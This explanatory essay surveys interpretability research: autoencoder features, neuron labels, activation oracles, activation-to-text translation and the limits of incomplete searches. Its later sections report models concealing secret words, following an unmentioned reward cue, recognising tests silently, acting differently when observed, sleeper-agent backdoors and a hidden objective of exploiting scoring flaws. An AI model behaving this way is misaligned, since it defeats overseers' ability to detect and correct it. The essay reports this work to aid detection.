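*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

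Groups of neurons seem to provide clues that narrow down the answer. In a pizza network that adds on a clock with 59 numbers, one group favours answers spaced about four apart, and three groups together single out the right answer. A clock network shows the same pattern. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail. The same explanation covers how both narrow down the answer, but predicting how strongly each favours it requires treating them separately.

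### When repeating a method changes the result

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can repeat a method to see whether they get the same result. A sparse autoencoder starts with random parameters, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in these starting parameters. Two autoencoders trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only about 30% of them.

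The 30% overlap alone does not show whether the other 70% of features are real. Each list could be a random selection of 131,000 from about 437,000 real features, since two such selections would share about 30%. The features that differ could also be arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations, in which case a third run would produce another division. In either case, a researcher who uses a single autoencoder sees only one of several possible lists.

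Circuit searches can also be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a later study by Méloux and others, tested a leading search method with new samples of prompts, reworded prompts and different settings, and found that the resulting circuits varied a great deal.

In these cases the model stays the same, so any disagreement comes from the method or the data. But Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts used different combinations of grids to solve the same task, so explanations of two such networks could disagree and both be right.

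### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also be stable and easy to understand without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used networks with random parameters as a null model, a comparison case in which nothing has been learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained new autoencoders on the randomised models.

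To score each feature, an AI model wrote a description of it, then used that description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were often similar too.

The researchers also tested a trained model in which every word received new random numbers each time it appeared, and the descriptions scored little better than chance. The score therefore drops when the activations have no consistent relation to the text, but it doesn't show whether the model learned that relation in training. A network with random parameters still processes the word "volcano" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and "the word volcano" is an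 accurate description of it.

Heap and colleagues looked for something more abstract by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, whereas most features in random models stayed tied to one token or a few, even in late layers. This difference suggests that some features of the trained models reflect learned computation, although entropy does not measure abstractness directly. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

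Brain researchers have had a similar problem. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A common analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested thousands of points, so some were bound to pass by chance. Similarly, if 100,000 neurons in a neural network have nothing to do with a behaviour and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 100 will pass.

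*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates, report how uncertain each one is, and test it against specific alternatives. A stricter threshold would eliminate most of the 100 lucky neurons, but it would not rule out the features found in the random Pythia models, because those respond reliably to particular words. To judge a score from a trained model, researchers need to know what a random model would score on the same test.

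### When the translation does the work

Matching a network to an algorithm also requires a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use a linear rule, which reads each variable from one or more directions in the activations. The formal definition of a match does not require the rule to be linear. Some networks represent the days of the week as a loop in their activations, which suggests that a linear rule could miss some variables.

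Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes meaningless if the rule can be as complex as we like, because under certain conditions any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer has different activations for different inputs, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of that layer's activations. The network must also have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

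If every input has its own activations, those activations are enough to identify the input. A complex enough rule can then use them to work out what value the algorithm's variable should have, even if the network did not compute it. When researchers swap in a different value, the rule can choose activations that make the rest of the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network then appears to carry out the algorithm, when the rule is actually doing so.

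Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like the ones about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one variable for the order in which the names appear. Their translation rule was a small neural network. When they applied it to Pythia models with random parameters, every swap produced the answer the algorithm predicted, even though those models could not do the task. The rule also matched trained models too small to do the task, though less accurately.

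The choice of rule also affected conclusions about where a network holds information. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear rules worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the variables were harder to access there. With a more complex rule, the difference between layers disappeared.

The proof shows that a matching rule exists, but not that researchers could learn it from a limited set of examples or that it would work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their rule on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low.

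### Ways to choose between explanations

The proof would not work if researchers could use only linear rules. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. In the largest, a linear rule's score roughly followed the model's ability during training, while a complex rule scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear rule look more trustworthy, but the team says it cannot formally justify that intuition. Even the linear rule sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

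Preferring shorter explanations would also rule out many bad matches, if the length of the translation rule counts too. A rule with thousands of parameters is a poor explanation of an algorithm with one variable. But Méloux and colleagues found that length could not single out one explanation of their logic networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. Length is more useful when researchers weigh it against accuracy, as they do in compact proofs.

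New predictions are a stricter test. For example, a translation rule that had scored perfectly on familiar names failed on the unseen ones. But predictions can only separate explanations that disagree about something testable. XOR has only four basic inputs, and all 85 circuits give the right output for each. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own would then fail if neurons outside it also helped produce the full network's answer.

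Some conflicts may remain after all these tests, and Méloux and colleagues consider whether that matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe motion using different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, several explanations of a neural network can be equally acceptable if they agree on what the user needs to know. An engineer who wants a smaller XOR network can keep any one of the 85 circuits and delete the rest. But one who wants to stop the network from computing XOR needs to know about the other circuits too, because disabling a neuron in one may leave another working.

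## What is lost when a mechanism is put into words

Even when researchers agree on an explanation, they usually share it in words, which leave out most of the numbers. For example, a neuron's activation might be 10 for an arrowhead, 6 for a cat's ear, 2 for a leaf and 0 for a ball. The label "active on pointed shapes" replaces these values with a category whose boundary readers have to decide for themselves. Readers who count a leaf as pointed will expect an activation higher than 2, and the rest will expect 0.

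A longer label, such as "strongly active on arrowheads, moderately on ears and slightly on leaves", covers these cases but not a pencil. Researchers have several ways to measure how much of a mechanism a short description can capture.

### Scoring automatic labels

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each label automatically. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, a language model first reads passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron. A model then sees only this label and some text, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when they are unrelated.

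Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how a wrong label can get a perfect score. OpenAI's test used the five passages that activated each neuron most and five random ones. Suppose, extending their example, that a neuron's activation is 10 on the year 2000, 3 on the word "millennium" and 0 on everything else, and that GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The five passages that activate it most all contain 2000. If 2001 and "millennium" each occur in one passage in 1,000, there is only about a 1% chance that either turns up in the five random passages, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

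A stricter test is to gather sentences that fit the label and check how often the neuron is active in them. If ten sentences mention 2000, ten mention 2001, and the neuron is active in only half of the twenty, the label's precision (the share of predicted activations that occur) is 50%. The next step is to search a large collection of text for places where the neuron is active. If 60 of 100 such places contain 2000 and the other 40 contain "millennium", the label's recall (the share of actual activations that it covers) is 60%.

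Huang and colleagues ran this test on 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, labels with higher scores from GPT-4 were no more accurate. OpenAI's team had also noticed that its labels were too broad.

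The labels were an even worse guide to what neurons do. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran similar swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had linked to the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activity closely followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the model did use such neurons, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

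Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not cover lasagne, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not cover question marks. Someone reading a stored label can't ask what was meant, as they could in conversation.

Labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At less than a tenth of a cent per label, researchers can easily produce far more labels than anyone will check. For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature in Llama 3.3 70B that a Google model labelled "clean and prepared processing". The feature's main effect on the output is to make words like "cleanup" and "cleaning"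 less likely, which isn't in the label. The page shows no text that activates the feature, so visitors can't check the label against examples.

Even an accurate label for what activates a neuron describes only its inputs, not its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the label would be the same either way.

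### Asking questions about activations

Newer methods translate a layer's activations into text directly, without labelling neurons or features first. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. If h is the oracle's list of activations at a placeholder and v is the list they want to interpret, the result is

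h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, viewed as arrows. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the researchers add (6, 8). They would add exactly the same for (30, 40), so the oracle receives the direction of the activations but not their overall strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three types. Some were questions about hidden instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

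They then tested whether oracles could extract secrets from 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models like these, so it must have got at least some of the secrets from the activations.

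On easier questions, an oracle may give the right answer without having read it from the activations. If the activations come from a passage about the Paris metro and the oracle is asked which country the model is representing, it might find "France" in the activations, or it might only work out that the nearby text mentions the Paris metro and supply "France" from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the second case text inversion and reports that it explains many apparent successes. Oracles also gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed to be specific.

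One way to test whether descriptions of a network's activations convey more than its input text is to give the model that writes them the text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks this model does just as well with the text alone. Success on those tasks is therefore not evidence that a method extracts information from the activations that isn't available from the text.

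Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce the problem with better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask something about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The answers became more specific, but the oracles still often made things up.

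Repeating the question helps to identify reliable answers. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 47% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. Accepted words were right 94% of the time, but only 19% of cases met the threshold. Out of 100 secrets, this would mean about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong.

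Even a one-word answer can lose information. When Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter or agree with the user, it tended to answer "No" regardless and was right 50% of the time. However, the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" did vary with the right answer. When cases were ranked by this gap, a random sycophantic case came above a random ordinary one 83% of the time.

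### Turning activations into text and back

Training an oracle to answer questions requires examples with known answers, but researchers seldom know everything a set of activations represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two language models. The first turns activations h into a description, and the second turns the description back into activations ĥ. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild h accurately. Both models are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, because without this step some runs produced garbled descriptions from which the second model could still rebuild the activations.

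The researchers measured how much survives the translation:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared distance from ĥ to h) / (average squared distance from the mean activations to h)

Their systems recovered between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the second model always guessed the mean, so the typical error is about 55% as large (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). Descriptions of up to about 500 tokens therefore leave out a good deal. They also leave out the overall strength of the activations, which the researchers removed beforehand.

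They also tested whether the descriptions worked through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the share recovered only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code. Condensing them to two or three sentences reduced it substantially, so in this case the shorter text was less faithful.

A description can help to rebuild activations without being true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The name was wrong, but it could still help the second model find the right topic. Deleting false claims related to the passage tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, though deleting true claims harmed it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to trust a claim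 more if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could test this advice only on claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers against which to check claims about what a model suspects or intends.

The descriptions have been most useful as leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, and even before "vodka", the only word in the message that might have suggested it. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in their original languages. They then found training data like this.

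The method is also limited to describing what the activations represent at one point in the network. It does not describe how the network computed them or which later parts use them. More training would not change this, so even a perfect description would be only part of a mechanistic explanation.

### Concepts a model is ready to name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the part of a model's activity that the model itself can put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, links each token in the vocabulary to a direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The researchers measure how steeply the final layer's activations change when the earlier layer's activations change, and average these slopes over 1,000 prompts. Averaging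 matters because a direction might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. If J is the grid of average slopes and U is the grid that turns the final activations into token scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

scores = U × J × h

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for the activations h. J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that a small number of these directions can produce in combination. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude's J-space makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and has room for only a few dozen concepts at once.

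Concepts in the J-space affect some tasks and not others. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

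When the researchers removed the most active J-space concepts throughout a text, Claude could still write fluently, classify sentiment and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning, however, dropped to nearly zero. The J-space is therefore very important for some kinds of reasoning, but a list of its contents would not explain how Claude keeps writing in Spanish.

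The other nine-tenths may still be describable. The lens links directions to single tokens, so in its basic form it misses concepts that take several tokens to express. People can also describe things that a model cannot easily report. For example, a researcher might find a feature outside the J-space that is active on Spanish text and label it accurately, even if changing it had no effect on what Claude says about the language.

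### Models' own accounts

A model's explanation of its own behaviour may also leave out what matters or invent a step, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying a one to add 36 and 59. Researchers can test for omissions by adding a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the code but nearly always gave an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward.

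The descriptions of the model's activations did mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model was using, because the edit contained neither an odd number nor a request for one. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the version of the model that outside developers use.

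Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before the final answer. Bauer and colleagues note that reading it often gives the same insight as questioning an oracle, with much less effort. But the chain of thought can leave out things that affect a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of its activations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it recognised the test.

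In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, by contrast, the suspicion appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions. The researchers had translated activations at only 50 tokens in each long response, and usually missed the passage where the suspicion appeared. Even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention it. Reading the text and translating the activations can therefore each miss something that the other would find.

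Introspection tests compare a model's reports with a state that researchers have created inside it. In one test, Anthropic told Claude that someone might have injected a thought into its activations, and asked what it noticed. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction from the Jacobian lens, Claude reported a thought about lightning, and it did the same for many other concepts. This shows that the injected activations affected the report, but the researchers had chosen the direction because it makes the model more likely to say "lightning". That effect could explain the report even if Claude has no separate ability to inspect its activations.

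Tests are more informative when the right answer is a different word from the concept being swapped in. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Claude gave Beijing as the capital and the yuan as the currency. Making the word "China" more likely would not produce these answers. The results show that Claude can use the concept in several ways, but not that it can accurately explain how it does so.

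A model asked afterwards about its behaviour can reread the whole conversation and infer a reason that played no part at the time. If someone asks whether an earlier exchange was a test, the model may connect clues for the first time. It might also conceal what it represents. For both reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to translate activations from the original response, though they acknowledge that the translating model could make inferences of its own.

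### Whether a short description exists

OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons may behave in ways that nobody can describe briefly. This is possible because there are far more patterns of neuron activity than short labels. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word labels, including meaningless ones. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways for a neuron to be active on some of 1,000 inputs and inactive on the others, so nearly all of these patterns have no ten-word label. Most would need about 64 words, even if every sequence of words described a different pattern. For a million inputs, most would need about 64,000 words.

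However, training does not choose patterns at random, and any regularity a neuron has learned makes a shorter description possible. The count shows that a short faithful description is not guaranteed, but we cannot infer from it how many neurons in a real network lack one.

The opposing view is that people may lack the right concepts, and that longer descriptions are a poor substitute for them. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers might describe a neuron as "active on 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19" and keep adding to the list. With the concept of a prime, they could replace the list and predict what happens at 23. OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have a word for. Cammarata's V shape for the cat-and-car neuron is a modest example of a better concept uniting cases that seemed unrelated.

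Readers have to learn a new concept before they can understand an explanation that uses it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might work better for explanations than ordinary words. A short program would make clear whether a question mark counts as sentence-ending punctuation, but only to people who can read it. Huang and colleagues argue that a restricted form of English with precise meanings would also require training, so it would lose much of its advantage over a programming language.

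Precision and recall on new inputs can show whether a proposed concept is better than a list. The concept should also shorten the descriptions of many neurons or features, as "prime" would in a network that does number theory. A new term that helps with only one neuron and takes a page to define just moves the long description into the definition.

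## How far an incomplete explanation can be trusted

However well researchers describe the parts of a network they have studied, most of the network remains undescribed. This matters most when they search a model for something harmful and report finding nothing, because someone then has to decide how much safer the model looks as a result.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users, and researchers examine 30% of the model's computation. If the mechanism lies in that part, they have an 80% chance of recognising it, and they never raise a false alarm. So if the mechanism exists, they have a 24% chance of finding it (0.3 × 0.8) and a 76% chance of missing it.

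Out of 1,000 such models, 100 contain the mechanism, and the researchers find it in 24 of them. The other 976 models get a clean result, but 76 of those still contain the mechanism:

76 / 976 = 7.8%

The search has lowered the probability only from 10% to 7.8%. Examining more of the model helps, though even a complete search leaves some doubt because the researchers fail to recognise one mechanism in five:

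| Share of the computation examined | Chance of missing the mechanism | Probability that it exists after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 52% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.2% |

These figures assume that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, but researchers look first where they expect to find it. If the 30% they choose has a 60% chance of containing it, a clean result lowers the probability to 5.5%. However, Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to hide information from known methods of inspection. If the chosen 30% had only a 10% chance of containing the mechanism, a clean result would lower the probability only to 9.3%.

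The calculation also assumes that the mechanism is all in one place. Suppose it has two separate halves, and researchers recognise it only if they examine both. The chance that they examine both is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and a clean result again leaves the probability at 9.3%. The assumption about false alarms matters less. If false alarms are equally common in models with and without the mechanism, they make clean results rarer but don't change how much a clean result lowers the probability.

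Researchers can estimate their detection rate by planting mechanisms and counting how many they find. If they find 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. With 30% of the computation examined, the final probability varies only from 8.8% to 7.3% across that range, so most of the remaining doubt comes from the unexamined part. Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

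Coverage is harder to estimate because researchers have no agreed way to measure the whole. Barez and colleagues describe a team that claims to have found "no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, but they have to assume that someone can measure the 30%. In another example, a team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. In the largest list for Claude 3 Sonnet, 1,000 features would be about 0.008% of the live ones. That percentage understates how much the search covered if the team chose well, but it doesn't account for anything missing from the list. Features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to harmful behaviour, much as ordinary cooking features contributed to the chocolate answer.

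Many researchers also search a more readable substitute for the model, such as a transcoder, and a mechanism missing from the substitute could still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend narrower claims. A team might report that it found no deception circuit among the parts and connections with the top 10% of importance scores, and say which tools it used.

### How explanations affect people

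A partial explanation can still be worth having if it helps people make better decisions. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs:

explanation utility = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation's utility is five percentage points. A second measure compares how often people fix a model's errors with and without the explanation. Neither measure relies on people's own ratings of how well they understand the model, which is sensible because confidence doesn't always match accuracy.

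*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, describes experiments on simpler AI systems. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

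In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

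Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and people accept its advice 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct. They will be right on 68% of questions. If explanations raise acceptance to 90%, they will be right on 74%, but they will catch only 10% of the AI's mistakes instead of 20%. For someone checking a model for rare and serious failures, the share of mistakes caught matters more than overall accuracy.

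Even experts can misjudge how far to trust an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about common tools for explaining models. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

These experiments used price formulas, highlighted words and charts, so the size of the effects may be different for circuits and features. The same risk still applies, because people judge circuits and features partly by whether they make sense. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable an explanation is and pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

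One suggestion for checking explanations written by AI is to have experts review a random sample, for example 5%, without knowing which ones automatic checks have flagged. If experts review 500 of 10,000 explanations and reject 50, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three points. Users then know how far to trust a typical explanation, but not which of the other 9,500 are wrong.

### Explanations against simpler tools

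Researchers can also test an explanation by using it. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents baseball, it should help to recognise text about baseball and to make a model write about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on both tasks, using two Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope autoencoders. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of the autoencoders' features.

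The simplest competing method was difference-in-means, the usual way to make a steering vector, using 72 texts that contain a concept and 72 that do not. For detection, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For steering, an AI judge gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined these with a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

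| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means at both detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the example texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (fifth row). For many concepts, then, the autoencoder had a feature useful for detection, but the label pointed to the wrong one. Steering did not improve, so a feature that recognises a concept well may be a poor way to produce it.

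Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. The word-counting score also suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to identify many of the concepts in these artificial texts. The comparison favours the simpler methods in one respect, because they need someone to name the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

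Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would improve steering too. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active throughout posts with a given tag and rarely active in others. They then dropped features with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches between feature and tag.

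On several of the websites, these features steered a Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in the earlier study, though not as well as prompting. The result held in a layer and on websites that the researchers had not used to tune their method. Leaving out the check on a feature's effect made surprisingly little difference, since features chosen only because their activity matched a tag usually did make the model write about that topic.

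This is good evidence that some autoencoder features have accurate labels and real effects. It is weaker evidence about typical features, because the researchers kept only the best matches. The comparison with LoRA is also rough, since the LoRA scores come from the earlier study's concepts. Topics such as baseball may be easier, and prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than for products.

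*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A linear probe that read the model's raw activations was close to perfect. Probes limited to a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. A feature list that looks clear can therefore lack information that the model's activations contain.

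None of these comparisons directly tests whether an explanation is true. Prompting is the best way to steer a model, but it doesn't show what happens inside. A feature could also describe a model accurately while having too small an effect to be useful. But if researchers justify an explanation as a way to monitor or control a model, comparing it with the simplest alternative is the right test.

Even a method that does best in such a comparison can later stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that no longer works produces no error message. They recommend continuously measuring performance in real use and switching to more cautious responses when a safeguard fails.

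### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing exercises come closer to the task that worries people most, which is finding a problem without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model that, like the one that recommended chocolate for soup, exploits scoring flaws, without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not.

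The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden objective in a real language model. It is much weaker evidence that access to the inside of the model made the difference. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which alone could have revealed the objective. Separating the effects of model access and data would take many more teams, some with only the parameters and others with only the data.

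Planted backdoors provide a second kind of test. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave deceptively only under certain conditions. Standard behavioural tests missed the deception, but later researchers detected it from the models' activations. This favours internal evidence, though a deliberately trained backdoor may leave clearer traces than deception that develops gradually.

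AI companies have begun to use internal evidence in their safety tests, and some of it appears in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test might be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The researchers identified a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and ran tests with the vector applied. Barez and colleagues note that the study does not fully explain how the model recognises a test, but the researchers did not need a full explanation to run these tests.

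The conclusions we can draw from such a test depend on whether the vector works as intended. If a model still behaves well with the vector in place, it may be safe in that situation, or it may still recognise the test in a way the vector does not affect. If it behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, or the vector may have damaged the model in some other way. Comparing the result with random vectors of the same strength would help rule out general damage. It would not show whether a model that behaves well still recognises the test, so good behaviour is another case of finding nothing after an incomplete search.

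### What different researchers expect

Some researchers conclude that interpretability should aim to reverse-engineer the whole network, because partial understanding can never rule out a hidden failure. Barez and colleagues call this position ambitious interpretability and associate it with Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this aim. He proposes starting with loose standards for features and circuits, then adopting stricter ones as methods improve.

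Cammarata's essay also argues that a whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata suggests that "deception" is probably made of smaller pieces that researchers will recognise only after studying the neurons around them. If so, searching directly for a deception feature is the wrong approach. Several OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic advance, while interpretability researchers were generally calmer. Mowshowitz does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

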